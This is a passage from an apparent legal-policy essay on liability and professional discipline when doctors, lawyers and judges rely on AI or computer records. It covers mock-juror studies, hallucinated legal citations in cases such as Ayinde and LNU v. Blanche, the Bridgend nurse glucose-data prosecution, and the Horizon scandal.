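| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

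(The published article gives the German doctors' second figure as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In the 2020 data, participants rated doctors 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was, but only 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose. The two decisions that participants rated most reasonable were also the two in which the AI's advice had been wrong for the patient. On these ratings, a doctor worried only about being sued would have had good reason to follow the system, although legal scholars had expected the law to punish doctors who followed unusual advice from a computer.

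Tobia and colleagues predicted that this incentive would strengthen as AI became more common. The later American figures do not support that, since the benefit of the AI's support fell to 0.42 points. But the two studies recruited people through different companies, so public attitudes may not have changed that much. In all three later groups, people judged it about equally reasonable to accept or reject non-standard advice.

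In a study published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge missed diagnoses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

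Telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI is perfect. If the error rate was low, it may also have persuaded participants that the bleeding was unusually hard to see.

The radiologist's way of working also matters. In a follow-up study published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI warning of bleeding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the story, one in which the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning, and one in which the radiologist looked first without the AI and again after the warning. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of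 medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found against the radiologist who looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for the one who looked twice.

Both radiologists made the same mistake, with the same result for the patient, so participants were judging the process. Judging the process is sensible in principle, and there is some evidence that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer protects a doctor's independence. But a hospital could require a hurried first look simply to improve its position in court. An extra reading also takes time that other patients may need.

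All these participants knew that the patient had come to harm and, in the radiology cases, that the bleeding was there. They saw no cases in which a radiologist had spared a patient unnecessary treatment by dismissing a false alarm, and such patients do not sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then undergo extra tests and suffer anxiety.

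Unlike real jurors, these participants did not discuss the case with each other or hear from experts on both sides. In Tobia and colleagues' study, about a third of those who finished failed the comprehension checks, although including them did not change the overall pattern. The results are also weaker evidence about England, where a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. Judges can still be affected by hindsight bias even though they know about it.

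### When nobody was careless

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) sees a different danger, that injured people will often be unable to sue anyone successfully. The argument concerns systems that outperform doctors by finding patterns no doctor can see. If such a system suggests a rare disease and the doctor disagrees, the doctor has no good way to decide which is right. A mistake may become apparent only when it harms the patient. With a personalised treatment, it may never become apparent, because nobody can know how the same patient would have done on another.

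Selbst reasons that when no human could have detected a system's error, the only decision left to judge is the doctor's earlier decision to use the system. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot fairly blame the doctor for missing the error. Holding the doctor liable anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Errors are then statistically certain to occur when the system is used, and no individual user is to blame for any of them.

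In Selbst's example, a hospital misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 patients it screens for cancer, and an AI system would reduce that to 50. But machines and people make different mistakes, so most of those 50 might have been diagnosed correctly under the old system. The hospital has done the right thing overall, but it has created new victims who cannot show that anyone was negligent.

Professionals can check many outputs. Selbst accepts this, and describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the past because they sought help early and received urgent treatment. Doctors could see how the model used each factor and so could spot the problem, and a doctor who followed the model regardless might be negligent. However, if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctors would not have known whether to believe it. Experience can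 also help. Staff at Duke University's hospitals developed a sense of when to trust a system that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

A misdiagnosis is not negligent just because it is wrong, so many of the original 100 patients would have had no claim under the old system either. Selbst's concern is strongest where a system replaces negligent human errors with errors for which nobody is legally at fault. If most of the human errors it replaces were not negligent, fewer people suffer harm and few lose a right to compensation.

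Another response is to make proof easier. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital or company that failed to keep or disclose information about its AI system. Bartlett's *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning* (2024) considers *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. The doctrine suits a surgical sponge left inside a patient better than a wrong prediction, because even a good system used carefully makes some errors, as the 30 that the checker missed illustrate.

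The patient may also have a claim against the hospital. Mayrhofer (2025) explains in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* that under German law an employer must choose, instruct and supervise its staff carefully and organise how they work with AI, but only has to take measures that are possible and reasonable. Clyde & Co expects that NHS trusts using AI will owe patients a duty they cannot pass on to anyone else.

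Selbst also discusses dismissed alerts, where the problem is limited human attention. The computer may record each dismissal, so a patient's lawyer can later show that the doctor closed the alert that mattered. A court could demand extraordinary attention from anyone who uses such a system, or accept that people cannot stay alert through hundreds of false warnings. Selbst expects the first approach to discourage use of the technology and the second to leave more injuries uncompensated. Since doctors override most drug interaction alerts, a court that followed custom would probably favor the second.

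### Changing what counts as careful oversight

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the online digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that the Hand formula fails for opaque systems. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by eye, so the burden of that precaution "effectively approaches infinity". Htin worries that courts will then assume from the accident that somebody must have been careless.

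The formula arguably still works here. An impossible check has an infinite burden, so the formula does not require it, and the court can consider other precautions, such as a biopsy or a test of the system before the hospital bought it. Hindsight remains a danger, though, and may be a greater one when no expert can reconstruct how the error happened.

Htin would replace the vague duty to oversee with specific ones. Organisations that use AI would have to design the work around human limits, for instance by having judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score. They would also have to train staff on how the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk standard. Developers and users would monitor systems and report failures, so that courts would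 have better figures for the probability of harm.

These duties would be easier to enforce than a general instruction to pay attention, because a court can establish whether a hospital provided training but can only guess how alert a doctor was. But Htin goes too far in suggesting that a breach would be "mathematically evident" whenever an organisation had skipped a cheap design step and serious harm followed. The claimant would still need evidence that the step reduces errors overall. In the worked example, a measure that made professionals slightly more willing to override the aid could increase the total number of errors. A developer could also formally comply with a risk standard without making its system much safer.

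Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask which division of liability would give everyone the best incentives, a question that negligence cases tend to leave aside. In their economic model, a manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI system and what to charge for it. A user then decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgment. For example, the system might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the user puts effort into judging whether treatment would benefit that patient.

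If the user knows how accurate the system is, the best rule in the model is to hold her liable for all the harm. She will then pay less for a less accurate system, because it exposes her to more liability, so the manufacturer has a reason to invest in accuracy. She also has a reason to put the right amount of effort into her own judgment.

This result changes when the user has automation bias, defined in the model as overestimating the system's accuracy. Such a user will pay too much for the system and put too little effort into her own judgment. The manufacturer can profit from her mistake by making the system less accurate or, less obviously, more accurate than is best. Making the manufacturer bear part of the liability often brings accuracy closer to the best level and, under some conditions, also leads the user to make more effort.

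The model supports sharing liability only when users trust the system too much, not when they trust it too little, as doctors and judges who discount good advice do. The model also assumes that both sides can afford to pay for the harm, which may not be true of a small software company.

Obidzinski and Oytana leave negligence out of their model because they assume that only users can observe their own effort. A court in a negligence case has to judge that effort, and hospital access logs can supply some of the evidence.

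## The duty to check in professional discipline

A regulator can discipline a professional who harmed nobody, whereas a patient cannot sue for negligence without an injury. If the patient in the allergy case had tolerated the penicillin, there would be no claim, but the General Medical Council could still ask why the doctor had not opened the letter. A disciplinary body judges a professional's conduct or fitness to practise to protect the public and its confidence in the profession.

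Common practice is also a weaker defence for lawyers than for doctors. A doctor sued in England can point to responsible colleagues who do the same thing. Lawyers have a nearly absolute duty to check their citations, so telling judges that their office did not normally do so has helped them little.

Most of the decided cases about AI involve lawyers, presumably in part because their mistakes appear in court documents, which opponents have a reason to attack and judges can check. By contrast, a letter that a doctor never opened stays in the patient's file.

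### Five cases that did not exist

Language models can produce convincing references to judgments that do not exist. The first such dispute to become famous was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such decisions, two lawyers relied on at least six judgments that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponent objected, they submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, largely because the lawyers had stood by the fakes instead of correcting them.

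The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two disputes together. In the first, a trainee barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against his local council. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it "may".

The High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work. Barristers' and solicitors' existing duties to work competently, put forward only arguable points and not mislead the court already required these checks.

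The barrister said she had copied the references from her own list of cases. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them, and her side compared the mistake to putting the wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The court thought this argument missed the point. She also described poor supervision and limited access to legal databases, but she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library.

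She denied using AI, though she later said she might have picked up AI-written summaries from internet searches without realising it. The court did not decide whether she had used it, but reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence. It did refer her to her regulator, and asked the regulator to look at how her chambers had supervised her.

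Her instructing solicitor ran a small legal charity that had a heavy caseload and had not normally checked barristers' citations. The judges accepted that the charity was overstretched, but suggested that this made professional standards more important. They referred him to his regulator too, mainly because he had responded weakly when the council's solicitor told him the cases were fake.

In the other dispute, an £89.4 million claim against a bank, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The High Court believed that the solicitor had not known this. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge handling the application, so a deliberate deception would have been bound to fail. He avoided contempt proceedings because he had acted honestly, but the court still found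 a "lamentable failure" to check and referred him to the regulator.

### What a lawyer's signature means

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied an equally strict duty. At a California immigration firm, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in briefs. The firm's managing lawyer signed an asylum brief that cited two invented cases and attributed quotations to real judgments that did not contain them. No licensed lawyer had read the cited cases.

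The firm first told the court that the invented references were typing errors, and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the points in the brief. At the hearing, a second lawyer from the firm said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that the brief's writer might have.

The Ninth Circuit located the breach in the signing and filing, not in the use of AI, because anyone who signs a document attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy. An invented case breaks the rules whether a machine or a person invented it. On this reasoning, it did not matter that the lawyer had delegated the checking, or that the firm said it banned AI. The lawyers also argued that the citations supported only minor points, but the court replied that every claim in a brief needs real authority.

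The clients won their appeal despite the fake citations. The court still suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months and, as ArcaMax reports, fined them $2,500 each. It said that lighter sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended the managing lawyer's suspension to the immigration courts. He argued that he had since improved his firm's checks and that a suspension would hurt his clients, but this did not persuade the board.

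The managing lawyer may not have shown automation bias, since he trusted his staff, and they apparently trusted the AI. A psychologist would want to distinguish trust in staff from trust in AI, but the duty to check applies in both cases.

That duty is easier to meet for invented cases than for real cases that a brief misdescribes. Suppose it takes one minute to confirm that a case exists and ten minutes to read enough of it to see whether it supports the point. For the 45 citations in the bank dispute, a lawyer would need 45 minutes to look up the cases and seven and a half hours to read them. The Ninth Circuit requires lawyers to do the reading. It expects misdescriptions to be the greater danger in the long run because they are harder to notice. It cites research in which two leading legal research products gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of test questions. The tests date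 from 2024, and current products probably do better.

### How many cases there have been

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet, so the true fall may be smaller. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and considers the problem fairly small overall.

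Most of these cases do not involve a disciplined lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five. The rest include warnings and orders to explain.

The British figures are much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases: 64% concern people representing themselves, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

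One of those 25 involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make "a judge or reader weep". The force removed the officer from frontline duty. This was more a misuse of AI than misplaced trust in it, since the officer apparently got the kind of statement requested.

Some recent penalties have been severe. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* because both sides had filed invented citations, according to the law firm Steptoe. She also barred two of them from her district's courts for two years. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports a ban for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted submissions.

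In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely. A federal court had ordered her to produce four cases it could not find, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. She had also neglected other clients, two of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so her suspension is weak evidence of how a court would discipline an otherwise careful lawyer for four fake citations.

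### When a judge signs the mistake

Judges have made the same error. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes, including invented quotations in the New Jersey opinion. In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked about the mistakes, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

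Neals also said that his chambers prohibited using AI for research and drafting. The following June, the Ninth Circuit dismissed much the same excuse from the immigration lawyers. The judges had corrected their rulings promptly and did not deny the AI use when asked, which are good reasons to treat them more leniently. Still, their staff had broken the rules or skipped a step much as law firms' staff do, and neither judge faced suspension.

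A judge can also adopt an invented case from a lawyer's draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500, although the trial judge had signed the order.

### Doctors, surveyors and child protection workers

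Published disciplinary decisions about doctors, nurses or social workers who followed an AI system are much rarer. Their professional bodies have mostly issued guidance, which gives some idea of how a tribunal might reason.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance that makes doctors responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation without an independent reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The guidance does not bind individual boards. Like the lawyers' rule, it sets a standard for how the professional reaches a decision, whatever the result.

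The guidance also expects doctors to document why they departed from an AI recommendation. This is sensible if the recommendation was good. But a busy doctor can avoid the extra paperwork by agreeing with the system, so the rule could encourage some of the deference it is meant to prevent.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a more detailed standard on the responsible use of AI, which took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds its members and the firms it regulates. When an AI output has a material effect on their work, surveyors must assess whether it is reliable and record their reasoning in writing. Firms must keep a register of AI risks and tell clients in advance when they will use AI. If a system produces too many outputs to assess one by one, the standard provides for checks on random samples.

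A lawyer could not meet the duty the Ninth Circuit describes by reading a random sample of the cases in a brief. This difference between lawyers and surveyors probably reflects their work. A surveying firm may use software to produce thousands of valuations, and a sample can show how often the software is wrong. But sampling does not help an owner whose house was valued wrongly and was not in the sample.

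The privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, investigated a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. In findings published in September 2024, it concluded that the report contained inaccurate information and played down the risks to a young child. The report presented a doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys, although the doll had featured in the concerns about the father's sexual behaviour. The regulator did not think the mistakes had changed the outcome for the child.

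The regulator found that the department had broken the state's privacy rules and ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff. Nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023, but the department had given them little specific training or guidance. A privacy regulator supervises organisations, so it would concentrate on the employer. A social work tribunal looking at the same report might have asked mainly why the worker had not noticed the doll.

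### Human tendency or lapse of character?

Disciplinary bodies could treat a professional's trust in a false output as a predictable human weakness or as a personal failing. The choice makes little difference to whether a lawyer has broken the rules, because that depends on what the lawyer signed. It matters more for the penalty and for how the regulator tries to prevent similar cases.

Judges and commentators often describe failures to check in terms of character. In *Withers* the judge condemned a "practice of blindly relying on technology". Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports on another federal judge, who barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, argues that carelessness implies haste, whereas uncritical reliance on invented authority "implies abdication".

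Many of the heavier penalties followed lawyers' dishonesty about their mistakes. The Ninth Circuit expressly linked the severity of its sanctions to the lawyers' repeated lack of candour. In Ontario, a tribunal suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT, according to Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*. Lying to a tribunal is a lapse of character, but it is not obvious that accepting a plausible citation without looking it up is one too. Garner's distinction between haste and abdication is hard to apply to a lawyer who did so once when busy.

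The same courts also treat the underlying mistake as predictable. The Ninth Circuit presented its decision as a warning about "the risks of overreliance on generative AI". The High Court concluded that published guidance was not enough, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. Those measures would make little sense if the only problem were a few lawyers of bad character. In August 2025, after a solicitor had given a court AI-generated citations, Victoria's legal regulator stopped him from running his own practice and required two years of supervised work. These conditions seem meant more to change how he works than to judge his character.

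Disciplinary bodies mostly accept that deference to information systems is predictable, but still hold the individual responsible for it. These positions are consistent, since the law also expects a tired driver to stop even though tiredness is predictable. But while a driver can usually pull over, a doctor halfway through a night shift cannot leave the ward, so a strict duty becomes unfair in the doctor's case.

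### The case for a strict duty

A strict duty to check gives lawyers and tribunals a clear rule. A lawyer who has to read every case cited does not need to estimate how reliable the current AI model is, and a tribunal does not need expert evidence about it. The duty also suits the task, because checking whether a case was invented takes little effort and gives a definite answer. Lawyers can also reduce the checking by citing fewer cases, whereas the doctor in the allergy case could not choose to have a shorter file.

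The duty to check also helps judges and clients trust lawyers' work. A judge with a full caseload cannot look up every reference, and opposing lawyers do not always catch invented ones. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. Clients are in a worse position because they usually cannot tell whether a legal argument is sound and rely on the lawyer they pay to know.

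The evidence on deterrence is weaker. *Mata v. Avianca* made headlines in 2023, yet Vaquill counts four American cases involving lawyers that year, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers' use of AI also grew enormously over those years, so there might have been even more cases without the publicity. If the recent fall is mainly due to better tools, as Charlotin believes, we can learn little from it about the effect of sanctions. The experiments on accountability suggest that people check more when they know beforehand that someone will review their accuracy. An opponent who looks up every citation provides that sort of review and may deter careless lawyers more than a distant tribunal does.

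### What a strict duty leaves out

A strict duty to check takes little account of people's working conditions. An essay on LexBlog argues that human review works only if reviewers have enough time, a manageable number of outputs and the authority to override the system. The High Court treated the trainee barrister's working conditions as a reason not to pursue contempt, but not as an excuse for failing to check. This strict rule is fair for invented cases, because anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists. It would be much harsher if a tribunal applied it to a doctor with forty patients, who would not have time to do the checks it required.

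Product design can also make a false output harder to recognise. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. People who use a search engine may not realise that the first text they read is AI-generated. Lawyers must still verify it before citing it, but a rule addressed only to them gives the search company no reason to label it more clearly.

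Warnings on the product may not be enough either. Joanna Goodman reported in the Law Society Gazette in 2026 that a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large firm, had used an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations against authoritative sources, but the lawyer still submitted an inaccurate citation. When the judge queried it, the lawyer replied with an AI-generated explanation that was also wrong. This is one case, but it fits the experiments in which general reminders had little effect.

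The supervising lawyers in that case did not know that their junior colleague had used AI. Critics worry that strict duties make such concealment more common, since admitting to AI use invites scrutiny. Courts have tried to counter this by rewarding honesty. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have*, reviewed 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers and found that judges often called admitting AI use the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Yet many lawyers denied it, perhaps because they were frightened or did not know what their staff had done.

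A ban on AI probably encourages concealment more than a duty to check does. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a junior who tells a supervisor "I used AI for this draft" has done nothing wrong and has given the supervisor a useful warning. In a firm that prohibits AI, the junior would be admitting to breaking the firm's rule, so the supervisor, who has to read the cases either way, is less likely to hear which draft needs the most attention.

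## Computer records and scores as evidence against professionals

Lawyers who cite invented cases are fairly easy to catch because anyone can look a case up. But the evidence against a nurse or a teacher may come from a database or a formula that only the employer, or the company that sold it, can examine. The body judging the professional must then decide how far to trust an information system, as the doctor did in the allergy case, and can make the same kind of mistake.

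### The missing blood tests

Nurses on the stroke ward of the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, south Wales, tested patients' blood sugar with a handheld meter and wrote each result in the paper notes. Police later found results in the notes that were not in the hospital's database, and concluded that the nurses had invented them. Thimbleby, a computer scientist who was an expert witness for the defence, reports in *Misunderstanding IT* (2018) that about 70 nurses came under investigation. Three nurses pleaded guilty to wilful neglect. Two others, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh, pleaded not guilty and stood trial in Cardiff. Cahill was accused of fabricating readings for six patients, and Pugh for four.

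In *R v Cahill; R v Pugh*, the trial judge traced what happened to a reading after a nurse took it (Crowther, 2017). (He gave the ruling on 14 October 2015, though its title says 2014.) The meter stored the reading until someone placed the meter in a dock, which uploaded the data. Software then checked each result. Results in the expected form went to a database called PrecisionWeb and then, through another program, to the patient's electronic record. The rest went to a reject folder.

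Genuine readings could end up in the reject folder for ordinary reasons. The meter required a scan of the nurse's identity and then the patient's, and a nurse in a hurry could scan their own card both times. The reading was still correct, but the system could not match it to a patient. Thimbleby counted about 700 of these double scans under 200 staff identities, a quarter of those in the database. The hospital's network also kept changing the addresses of its computers, and uploads failed until PrecisionWeb recognised the new ones.

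The prosecution first relied on a selective export from PrecisionWeb, which held 130,978 glucose readings, and later on what it said was the entire database. The two exhibits matched. Phillip Starling, an expert from the healthcare research institute ECRI, considered the meters robust and had no concerns about the transfer of their data to PrecisionWeb. But neither exhibit included the reject folder. The prosecution's barrister produced a copy partway through the hearing, after the jury had been sworn in. The folder had been served early in the case, but neither side had seen why it mattered.

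Starling and Thimbleby spent two days examining the folder together. It contained details of 18,546 rejected tests, and none matched the readings that the nurses were accused of inventing, which seemed to help the prosecution. However, the file names suggested that somebody had deleted many files, and some files were empty, which the system did not allow. Thimbleby's charts show long periods without a single reject and brief periods with almost twice as many rejects as accepted tests. Both experts agreed that the folder had lost a significant amount of data.

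A technician from Abbott, which made the meters and the database, had visited the hospital in 2013 because the system was running badly. He had moved rejected readings back into the main database. Nobody had told him about an investigation, so he treated the work as routine and kept no notes. At the hearing he could not remember which staff identities he had been asked to search for, or whether he had found any matches. Thimbleby writes that the technician deleted data, but the ruling does not settle what happened to the missing files.

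The judge compared the data to a stream that splits in two, with one branch running into a tank and the other into an open pool that may leak. The prosecution had examined the tank carefully, but a reading missing from it might have gone into the pool and leaked away. He excluded the database searches under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which lets a judge keep out prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair. The prosecution wanted the jury to decide what to make of the experts' evidence, but the judge called this "unrealistic and faintly desperate" because the experts largely agreed.

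The prosecution could still have tried to prove its case from the meters alone, but it offered no further evidence and the nurses went free. The judge found only that the database could not show that the nurses had skipped the tests, and made no finding that they had taken them.

### What a missing entry can prove

A missing record is stronger evidence that a result was invented when the system rarely loses genuine results. Suppose nurses write down 10,000 results and invent 100 of them. All 100 will be missing from the database. If the system also loses one genuine result in ten, another 990 will be missing, and only about 9% of the missing results will be invented. If it loses one in 1,000, about ten genuine results will be missing, and about 91% of the missing results will be invented. At a loss rate of about 1%, a missing result is equally likely to have been invented or lost.

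Nobody in Cardiff knew the true reject rate. The 18,546 rejects are about one in eight of all the tests in the folder and the first export combined, but the folder was incomplete and the two files may not cover the same period.

Ten missing readings would be much stronger evidence against a nurse than one if the system lost readings at random, but a nurse who habitually scanned their own card twice would lose readings repeatedly for the same reason. The prosecution planned to use the double scans as evidence of the nurses' bad character, although double scanning could also explain the missing data.

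The investigators looked for innocent explanations, such as nurses miscopying a number or writing down the wrong time, and had the manufacturer test the meters. According to Thimbleby, they never asked whether the computer systems had failed. More than 20% of the database entries carried an error flag, and one file showed a four-year gap between a test and its arrival in the database. If the police had those flags and never looked at them, this was close to weak automation bias, and less excusable than the doctor's mistake in the allergy case, because the police had years to investigate and the doctor had only part of a night.

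The meters could not have filled the gap completely either. Each stored about 2,000 readings, and staff had used some meters for nearly 5,000 tests. Thimbleby also found that at least two meters the police had not seized had been docked on the ward during the period.

The three guilty pleas are hard to interpret. Those nurses may have invented readings, and a guilty plea is normally good evidence of guilt. But English courts reduce a sentence by up to a third for an early plea, which gives defendants who see no way to challenge the computer records a reason to plead guilty. The three nurses entered their pleas before anyone understood the reject folder. Thimbleby reports that courts later sent some of them to prison and gave others community service.

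A prosecution in London collapsed in a similar way. Philippa Brown, a children's nurse at the Evelina London Children's Hospital, was accused of taking drugs from secure Omnicell cabinets for her own use. Her barrister's chambers, Garden Court Chambers, reports that prosecution witnesses could not explain a series of errors in the cabinets' reports. The technical officer who had produced the reports accepted that he could not vouch for their accuracy, and the judge directed the jury to acquit. The chambers adds that hospitals throughout the UK use these cabinets, and that earlier prosecutions and disciplinary cases had relied on their reports. This account comes from the winning side. The faults give a nurse disciplined on the basis of such a report good reason to ask about the cabinet's history of errors, though they do not show that other reports were wrong.

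### The presumption of computer reliability

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document.

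Section 69 was less demanding in practice than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working and said that an expert would rarely be necessary.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. It reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious or due to mistakes in the data entered. Parliament agreed, and the common-law presumption has applied since 2000. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, an accused person can rebut it by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was.

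Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have the evidence needed to meet that burden without access to the system, even though the burden is light in theory. Error logs, lists of known bugs and records of engineers' visits belong to the organisation that owns the computer or the company that built it. A nurse cannot ask for a reject folder without knowing that the system has one.

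The Cardiff ruling does not mention the presumption that a computer was working properly, which would not have settled the main question of whether the database was complete anyway. A computer can work exactly as its owners intended and still not contain a reading that a nurse took. The hospital's administrators had sensibly configured the system to reject readings without a valid patient number, because nobody could safely attach such a reading to a patient.

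### Horizon and the limits of section 69

The Post Office Horizon scandal is the main reason politicians now want to change the presumption. Horizon was the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to post office branches. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated this as theft or false accounting by the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters.

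The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with Horizon and had in effect reversed the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall recorded by Horizon as a real loss and expecting the accused to show otherwise. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

Under the presumption, the Post Office had to show that Horizon worked only if a defendant first produced evidence of a fault, and the Post Office was withholding some of that evidence. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft, so no jury considered Horizon's reliability in their cases.

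It is less clear that section 69 would have protected the subpostmasters. The Post Office could have called a witness to say that the system was working. It did call a Fujitsu engineer at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

The parliamentary debates give another reason for doubt. In a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, blamed the presumption for the conviction of a Northumberland postmistress, which had just been overturned. But the Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Campaigners are also trying to clear people convicted on the evidence of Capture, the program that branches used before Horizon. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections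 not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders (2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that those convictions were unsafe. A rule that only requires someone to say the computer was working gives little protection if that witness is mistaken or nobody challenges them.

### A call for evidence without an answer

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it.

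In February 2026 a group of peers tried to force a decision. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti that would have brought back section 69. The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported admissibility requirements in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the government was still evaluating the responses and wanted to avoid unintended consequences. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

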